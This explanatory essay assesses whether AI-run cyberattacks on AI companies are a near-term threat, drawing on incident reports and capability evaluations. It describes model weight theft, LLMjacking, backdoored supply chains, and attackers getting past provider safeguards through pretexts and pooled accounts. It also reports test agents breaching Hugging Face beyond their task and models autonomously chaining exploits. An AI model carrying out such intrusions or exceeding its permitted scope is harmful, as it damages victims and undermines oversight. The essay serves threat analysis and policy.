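# Are AI-Powered Cyberattacks on AI Companies and AI Systems a Realistic Near-Term Threat?

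## What the claim says and what would count as a case

An AI-powered cyberattack is an attempt to break into computers in which artificial intelligence does some or all of the technical work. The claim is that such attacks on AI companies and AI systems are a realistic near-term threat, even though nobody had documented a large-scale case when the claim was made. An AI company is a firm that develops, hosts or distributes AI models, from frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic to platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. An AI system is a model in use together with the software around it (connectors, plug-ins, gateways and agents). "Near-term" means one to three years, during which attackers, defences and most software should still resemble today's.

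The first half of the claim had wide support by the start of 2026, at least in a general form. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) surveyed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and others and found broad agreement that frontier models, the most capable of their time, can accelerate cyber threats. That agreement was about cyber threats in general, and applying it to attacks on the developers themselves requires a separate argument.

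The second half quickly became outdated. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that general-purpose AI systems had "not been reported to conduct end-to-end cyberattacks in the real world". In TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, objected that this "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits.

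Later attacks made the assessment out of date. After a breach in July, Hugging Face described the intruder as "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system", as quoted in ITWeb's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*. From late September, one hacker's agents targeted more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. In November, Google's threat analysts announced what they believed was the first fully automated AI attack, by Russian-speaking hackers, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

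Large attacks run by AI are therefore on record, but as of early December 2026, none of them both targeted an AI company or AI system and was ordered by someone hostile.

### How an intrusion works

Breaking into a company takes a series of steps, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists as reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities, developing the attack, executing it, keeping access and carrying out the objective. Four stages matter most for following the cases.

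1. The attacker finds a way in, through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong file.
2. The attacker gains privileges, turning a foothold with few rights into an administrator's control.
3. The attacker moves through the network from machine to machine, usually with passwords and keys picked up on the way.
4. The attacker takes data, or alters or destroys it.

Hugging Face's account of the July breach runs in the same order.

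Full automation came late because an intrusion requires a long chain of steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and a program gets each one right nine times in ten. If it cannot recover from an error, it finishes only about one attempt in three (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI systems failing in this way. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and could not get past simple errors without human help. The calculation does not apply to a program that detects a failed step and tries another route.

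An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on.

Attackers often get in through a software flaw, which may be a zero-day or an n-day. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. WTOP News' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days engineers have had to prepare a fix. An n-day is a flaw that has been disclosed or patched but remains open on systems whose owners have not updated them. N-days remain dangerous even after a patch exists, because the patch reveals where the flaw was and attackers can try to exploit it before administrators install the update. Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi*, a Polish account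 of Google's findings, describes how agents in the Russian-speaking hackers' system, exploit_agent, turned security patches into working attacks. Automation helps attackers with both kinds of flaw, though with n-days it only has to produce a working attack before the victim installs the fix.

### AI as the tool and AI as the target

AI can be both a tool for attackers and a target. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mostly describes AI as a productivity tool that helped attackers do reconnaissance, deceive employees and write malware faster. The May 2026 edition describes AI as both an engine for attackers and a "high-value target". That edition also covers TeamPCP, a criminal group that targeted AI software to get into the networks of the firms using it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims by tampering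 with software or services they rely on.

The claim covers only attacks that use AI and also target an AI company or AI system. It doesn't cover a thief who steals from an AI company with twenty-year-old methods, or an AI agent that steals from a tractor manufacturer.

Attacks also vary in how much of the work AI does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes uplift, where AI makes a human attacker better or faster, from autonomy, where AI is the primary operator from reconnaissance to final objective. In an AI-assisted attack, which is a form of uplift, people direct the steps and use AI for some tasks. In an AI-run attack, AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps.

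AI has to do only "most" of the work, so an attack can still count if people are involved. In the majority of the operations that Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers, AI executed or orchestrated the work, while humans set the targets and reviewed the results. The division of labour was similar in the campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, where its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the activity, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). A stricter definition that allowed no human involvement would exclude nearly every case, since a person normally decides to carry out the attack.

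Attackers can use a commercial AI model and try to get around its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account checks that make a model or its provider refuse harmful requests. They can also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter, and use it offline, where no provider is watching.

### What an attacker could want from an AI company

The target that security researchers discuss most is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" because they embody the expensive data, computing power and algorithmic work that went into the model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) once the model is trained. To use stolen weights, a thief needs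 only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. Whoever had the weights could run the model without safeguards or monitoring, and the developer could not recall it.

RAND counts at least one known leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Frontier model files run to terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because such large transfers are easier to notice. How much help defenders need is disputed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, a Romanian summary of Google's third-quarter findings, says extortionists threatened to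 publish the proprietary models of several health care, media and technology firms unless they paid.

Research secrets are smaller than model weights and harder to guard. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and that many more employees need to know it than need to copy the weights. OpenAI has responded by letting staff see only the projects they have clearance for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. A rival that obtained such secrets would avoid repeating the developer's failed experiments and could apply the methods to its own models.

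Computing power and model access attract a more ordinary kind of criminal. DCNews reports that in April 2026 investigators at Google's Mandiant unit found intruders who had taken over an organisation's cloud accounts solely to start powerful AI processors at its expense. LLMjacking is the related trade in stealing or reselling someone else's paid access to AI models. The victim is billed for a capable model that the buyer uses under the victim's name. Stolen access can also support further attacks, because an attacker who runs agents at scale has to pay for them or steal them.

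The October 2026 breach of OpenCode, a maker of AI coding tools, was of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that intruders reached a service where customers had stored their access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. OpenCode mentioned distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* reports that outside experts doubted that anyone had shown this.

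Customer data is a familiar target, but AI companies hold an unusual concentration of it. People type into AI systems what they would once have kept in separate places, such as source code, contracts and medical questions, and businesses connect those systems to their own databases. A theft would expose the customers' secrets along with the company's, and stolen access keys could let attackers into the customers' own systems.

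An attacker may also try to plant a backdoor or a hidden objective by tampering with a model during its development. A backdoor makes the model behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models in experiments. It adds that nobody has established whether an outsider could do this in practice, and that some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

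Tampering with distribution is better documented. DCNews reports that TeamPCP planted backdoors in tools that AI coding assistants use, and altered the descriptions of software packages so that the assistants recommended malicious packages. If tampering succeeded, everyone who trusted the model or package would receive the attacker's changes, possibly without knowing it.

Specialists put theft and sabotage by states near the top of their worries. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the work that AI security needs, and they ranked a national strategy to deter such operations first in importance. The ranking reflects how concerned these leaders are, not how often such operations happen. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security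 testing to AI laboratories.

### The four-part test

A full case of the threat would be a large-scale attack on an AI company or AI system, run by AI and ordered by a hostile person or state. Each of these conditions excludes something that could be mistaken for evidence.

To count as a case, an attack has to be run by AI, because human labour has limited serious hacking. A skilled intruder who asks a chatbot for help is still limited by their own time, while agents can work on many victims at once and around the clock. Agents are also cheap. The campaign that Forlini describes cost about $5,000 in model fees, or roughly $50 for each company breached.

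The target matters because success against one kind of victim is weak evidence of success against another. exploit_agent attacked the websites of French media, entertainment and education organisations, according to UA.News' *Google reports likely first fully automated AI cyberattack*. A frontier laboratory has more to steal and, presumably, better security.

An AI intrusion is an attack if someone ordered it with hostile intent, and otherwise an accident. OpenAI's test agents breached Hugging Face while looking for a solution to a benchmark, and OpenAI says they were narrowly focused on that goal. A spy with the same abilities would have looked for different things and tried to keep their access. Attacks and accidents also need different remedies, because keeping out a foreign intelligence service is a different job from containing one's own test agents. The breach is still strong evidence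 of what AI agents can do, regardless of who gave the order.

Scale is the least exact of the four. It can mean many victims, a very large operation, or a single loss with effects far beyond one firm, such as the loss of a frontier model's weights. Without a requirement of scale, any failed probe would count. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes one from 2026, in which an operator used an agent to attack software for building AI applications. The agent failed, picked another target on its own and eventually got stuck, and the operator went back to working by hand.

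| Case | AI-run | AI target | Hostile order | Large scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025): state-sponsored hackers had Claude do most of a spying campaign | Yes | Not reported | Yes | In part: about 30 targets | AFP |
| TeamPCP's supply-chain attacks (2026), among them the LiteLLM compromise: criminals tampered with AI software | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Likely, through the software's users | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
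| Hugging Face (July 2026): OpenAI's test agents broke in | Yes | Yes | No | Yes in effort, limited in known loss | ITWeb |
| Attempt on AI-building software (2026): an operator's agent got stuck | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deepwatch |
| Mass campaign (from September 2026): agents breached about 100 companies | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Forlini |
| OpenCode (October 2026): intruders reached stored model keys | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | No | Infosecurity Magazine |
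| exploit_agent (November 2026): agents attacked French websites | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | UA.News |

Better information could change some of these entries, most easily OpenCode's. Forlini describes an autonomous model that attacked the company for 48 hours. UA.News, following TechCrunch, also reports 48 hours of attempts but attributes them simply to attackers. A victim sees requests arriving at its servers, but rapid, nonstop requests can come from an agent or an ordinary script. The attacker, or the provider whose model the attacker used, has the records that would settle the question. Even if those records confirmed an agent, the case would fall short on scale, since the breach affected 1.4 percent of the users of one OpenCode service and the largest individual loss Forlini mentions was $1,700.

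## The argument from capable general models to attacks on their makers

Since no attack on record meets all four conditions, the expectation that one will come rests partly on an argument with five premises.

1. Training on large and diverse data gives a model offensive skill as a by-product of general skill at coding and reasoning.
2. Skilled attackers can get such models despite the safeguards.
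3. The models add something that those attackers lack.
4. AI companies are worth attacking.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from the models as attackers do.

The first four premises imply that people have the means and a reason to attack AI companies with AI. If the fifth is false, they would still attack, but fewer attacks would succeed.

### The forecast of 2018

Much of this reasoning predates today's models. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted that AI would make skilled attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They expected programs to learn from past software flaws to find new ones, and attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. They also doubted that developers could keep dangerous AI code from everyone, because well-resourced attackers could obtain it by espionage.

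"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, identified no publicly documented attack that used AI. It cited a survey in which 62 percent of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. Public evidence of an attack run largely by AI came more than seven years after the report, when Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 spying campaign in November 2025. The yearly State of AI report calls that campaign the first AI-orchestrated cyberattack. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI.

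The forecast predicted the direction more accurately than the mechanism. In one of its scenarios, criminals use neural networks to improve fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Attackers today mostly use the same general language models that other customers use for office work and programming.

### Premise 1: offensive skill as a by-product

Finding, fixing and exploiting a software flaw all depend on the same understanding of it. Suppose a program stores a user's name without checking its length. A reviewer has to work out which input overruns the space reserved for the name and what the program does then. A programmer who adds the missing check can use that input to confirm that the program now rejects it, and an attacker can use it as the starting point for an exploit.

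Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company announced in April 2026, followed this pattern. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and writes a bug report with a working demonstration. Such a report would be useful to both security testers and attackers.

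Exploiting a flaw takes more work than finding it, because a flaw that crashes a program does not by itself give an intruder control. In March 2026, Anthropic still judged its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was much better at exploitation than Opus 4.6. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that they were less worried by Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws than by its ability to turn them into components of an attack and join those into a complete chain. The defensive and offensive skills are therefore closely related, though the offensive one can arrive later.

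It is disputed whether the skill is a by-product. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for it, and that it followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, states a suspicion that Anthropic did train the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Hacking would suit that method because a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded. Outsiders cannot inspect the training to check.

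Other evidence is consistent with offensive skill being a by-product of general capability, but does not prove it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models since 2023, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to the first expert-level ones in 2025, while their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 40 percent. The premise predicts that general and offensive skill would grow together in this way, but so would training aimed at both. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that other leading AI companies have made announcements similar to Anthropic's, so the skill does not depend on one firm's methods.

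Models with offensive skill already exist, so the dispute over where that skill comes from matters more for the future than for the present. If it comes with general skill, every developer of a good enough coding model also produces a hacking tool, whether it means to or not. If it takes special training, a developer could leave that training out.

Attackers can also add expertise to a model after training. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw them experimenting with a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that contains knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases. WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws for rewards, collected the cases between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in gives the model this material to read as it works, and the model picks up patterns from it without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.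 Google says this steers the model to analyse code as an experienced specialist would and to look for logic flaws it might otherwise miss.

This is close to what Brundage and colleagues forecast, and it shows how easily attackers can repurpose records that researchers compiled to get flaws fixed. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Google describes experiments and does not link the plug-in to any break-in. The attackers' interest in the plug-in also suggests that they found gaps in the general model's own skill.

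General reasoning matters for finding logic flaws. A fuzzer finds errors that make a program crash, but a program with a logic flaw keeps running and does the wrong thing. The zero-day that Google reported in May was a logic flaw in a login check, which relied on a developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust. A reviewer cannot notice such a mistake without understanding what the developer intended. Google finds that frontier models are increasingly able to understand this intent, although they still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies.

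### Premise 2: getting hold of a capable model

The simplest way for attackers to get access to a model is to buy an account. The provider can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and ban customers, so attackers try to make each account expendable. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked group, known for targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia, that used tools for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If a provider bans one account, the group can switch to another. Other attackers exploit free trials, which leaves the provider paying for the attack, or use stolen access, a practice called LLMjacking.

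An attacker with an account still has to get useful answers from the model, and often uses a pretext to do so. A group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and presented its search for flaws in router software as an audit. Providers find such requests hard to screen because real auditors make them too, and refusing them all would also turn away the people who fix the flaws.

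Developers have responded by keeping their strongest models from the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, and OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release. An attacker cannot simply subscribe to a model restricted this way.

Attackers who run open-weight models don't have to go through a provider. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can cheaply retrain it to drop its safeguards. How useful this is to attackers depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that two leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months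 for open models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must complete a long attack from start to finish, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The second model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the main simulated network.

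AISI treats the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. A stalled run also does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, unlike those of a well-protected company. AISI did not tune the open models for any of the tests, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

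AISI warns against using its figures to project that an open model will match the skill of Mythos Preview 4 to 7 months after its April 2026 debut, between August and November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and open developers may not repeat them on schedule. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

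An attacker needs a model good enough for the target, which may be much weaker than the best available. Remler (2026) makes this point in *Red Lines* about Chinese models, which he says can already contribute meaningfully to offensive operations. He argues that governments should measure what these models can do, because focusing on how far they trail American models encourages complacency whenever the gap widens. The second premise is therefore well supported for models that are some months old, but much less certain for the newest restricted ones.

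### Premise 3: what a model adds for people who can already hack

A model could help a skilled attacker do the same job faster, do it at a larger scale, or do something they couldn't do before. Speed matters most with n-days, which are publicly known vulnerabilities, because the attacker has to exploit them before the victim installs an update.

Brundage and colleagues call an AI system scalable if adding computing power or making copies of it lets it complete many more instances of a task. They observed that attackers used to face a trade-off between volume and effectiveness, because a message tailored to one victim works better than a generic one but takes skilled labour to write. AI lets attackers tailor messages and still send many of them. Google reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, building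 up an arsenal of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI.

This approach can be cheap. AISI calculates that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

A new ability is something the attacker could not do before at any speed. It is easy to show that models give beginners new abilities. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is harder to show for experts, but Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, suggests that models can find things skilled people have missed. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*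 (Rescorla, 2026) makes the more modest claim that existing models are capable enough to be useful to attackers, which is all the third premise requires.

The three gains do not matter equally when the target is an AI company. There are few frontier laboratories, so the ability to attack a thousand firms at once is less useful to someone targeting them than to a ransomware gang. Scale could still help an attacker examine all the suppliers, software libraries and connectors around one laboratory at once. A new ability would matter most against a company that had already fixed every known vulnerability.

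One objection is that states, the attackers with the most obvious interest in frontier models, already employ skilled hackers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, lists Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. It adds that some experts think today's commercial products cannot protect an internet-connected system against a state. If that is right, a state could steal from an AI company without help from AI.

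But skilled people are scarce even in intelligence services. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to help well-resourced attackers mainly by increasing the rate at which they could operate. Consistent with this, Google reports that groups linked to China and North Korea have shown particular interest in using AI to find flaws. Their interest shows that they expect some benefit, but not how large it is.

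A related objection is that cheap old methods still work. The criminals who attacked AI software in early 2026 used what Google calls traditional supply-chain tactics. The Cipher Brief mentions two earlier cases that didn't need an AI agent: a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that of a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

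However, AI also makes the old methods easier. Google has seen attackers ask models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which helps them write convincing messages to the right employees. The objection is therefore weak evidence that attackers will do without AI. It does make it less certain that the next serious theft from an AI company will count as an AI-powered attack, because the thief could simply bribe an employee or use a stolen password.

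### Premise 4: why the makers are worth attacking, and the feedback worry

AI companies hold model weights, research secrets, computing power and customer data, all of which have obvious buyers or users. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the most valuable of these assets. They may be more capable than any model on sale, and some help automate AI research. A thief could also use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones by distillation, benefiting from the developer's spending without needing as many chips.

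The value of a stolen model depends on the thief's alternatives. If a free open model is only four months behind, most criminals have little reason to steal the weights of a closed one, though a state that wants those four months might still do so. The second and fourth premises are therefore in some tension, because a narrow gap between open and closed models gives attackers better tools but makes the closed weights less worth stealing. Restricted releases add to the incentive for theft, since outsiders who can't rent a model can get it only by stealing it.

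One worry is a feedback loop in which a stolen model helps the thief steal a better one. Someone who stole a model with strong hacking skills could run it on their own machines to find unknown flaws in widely used software, including software that other AI companies run. Those flaws could help the thief break into another developer and steal a newer model that is even better at finding flaws. The Cipher Brief describes the first part of this sequence, warning that stolen models could help Chinese hackers find zero-days and write malware that evades detection.

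Several things could break the loop. The thief needs enough computing power to run the model at scale. The advantage also shrinks as competitors release models of similar skill and as defenders repair the flaws that such models find. The loop would accelerate only if each theft made the next one easier by more than these effects made it harder, and there is no public example of a stolen model being used to steal another.

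A milder version of this threat doesn't require stolen weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that connects software to many providers' models, could have exposed many customers' access keys. It also warns that intruders who reach a company's internal AI systems could use them to search for sensitive data or move deeper into the network.

### Premise 5: the balance between offence and defence

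The most serious objection to the argument is that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Security researchers discuss this as a question about the offence-defence balance, or which side gains more when a technology improves both attack and defence.

Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose a product has 100 exploitable flaws and its maker repairs 95 of them. If an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7^5). Repairing 99 would reduce that chance to 30 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs.

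That calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same model and the defender goes first, the attacker will tend to arrive at flaws the defender has already fixed, and the 30 percent figure is too high. But separate runs of one model find different flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and could not have known in advance which run would find the most serious flaw. An attacker who can pay for more runs than the defender did may still find something new.

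Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win eventually and compare language models with fuzzers. When fuzzers were first used at scale, people feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and attackers did. Fuzzing is now routine in protecting important open-source software. Anthropic expects developers to use models similarly, to remove flaws before shipping code, but it concedes that the transition may be "tumultuous". Anthropic sells such models, so its long-run optimism deserves some caution.

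During the transition, defenders can find flaws much faster than they can fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Human specialists check the most serious reports before they go to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and test a fix, and users have to install it, while an attacker can skip nearly all of these steps.

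The limited release of Mythos Preview was meant to give defenders a head start, which can last only roughly until open models catch up. Anthropic withholds technical details for up to 135 days (about four and a half months) after it reports a flaw. If maintainers took all of that time to fix a flaw found at a model's release, and an equally capable open model followed 4 to 7 months after the release, users would have at most about two and a half months to install the fix, and possibly no time at all.

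Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against slower effects, since attackers need time to build tools around a new model. Özcan and colleagues had cautioned in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models was not evidence of their safety.

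Brundage and colleagues did not predict whether attack or defence would have the advantage in the long run, but asked which defenders would benefit. They expected defence to do well where a solution is visible, fits existing incentives and needs little new coordination. They expected governments and major corporations to get new defences first, while small firms and individuals would depend on protection built into the products they use. People harmed by a breach often cannot improve the security of the company that holds their data, which weakens the pressure to use existing defences.

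By this reasoning, the fifth premise is weakest for the frontier laboratories and stronger for the smaller firms around them. A laboratory can run its newest model over its own code before outsiders have access to a comparable one. It can also search the open-source components it relies on, but it cannot make volunteers fix them quickly or make its customers install the fixes.

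## Controlled tests of what models can do and how much they help people

Researchers can test two of the five premises directly. They test whether general models have offensive skill by giving a model a network to break into and recording how far it gets. They test how much a model helps attackers by giving it to one group of people but not another, then comparing how the groups do on the same hacking tasks. In 2026, tests of models alone gave much more worrying results than a RAND trial with people.

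### The Last Ones, a simulated company network

AISI starts with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. Success on these tasks doesn't show that a model can link dozens of steps across a whole network.

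AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, to test the whole chain. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and a machine stocked with standard hacking tools. It must map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software behaves. To finish, it must take sensitive data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can also score a run that stops partway.

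The model works as a simple agent with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. The software around it condenses earlier parts of the record during the run.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck on that simulation's ordinary office computers rather than the industrial ones.

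Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for three successes and about 26 to 88 percent for six, so the increase from three to six could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later checkpoint had improved. AISI also found that models were still making progress when they reached the token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better.

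### How fast the length of tasks is growing

To compare models over time, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It runs each model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

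AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. AISI also used results from METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. Software engineering is broader than hacking but related to it, so the similar doubling time makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to AISI's own tasks.

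Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the suite could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

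These doubling times describe progress on self-contained tasks. They don't imply that a model with an eight-hour horizon could carry out any intrusion that would take a person eight hours, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, even though they easily do others that people find hard.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's own policy for severe risks, and Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

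- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added protections and closed unnecessary openings. Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns the first condition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts gave Astra a target, the target's source code and common research tools. The experts then supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, which a human researcher working with an agent would normally do.

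One target was a widely used web browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

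Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, is weaker evidence because OpenAI suspects that the training data included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days during this test.

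An outside test supports part of OpenAI's conclusion. The security company Irregular tested both models on 226 challenges using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile phone. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, however, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

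OpenAI's and Irregular's results are compatible because they tested the model on different targets under different conditions. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. Whether that is enough is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI was judging its own product. It had commercial reasons both for and against using the label, which advertises the model's power but also requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of the release to build them.

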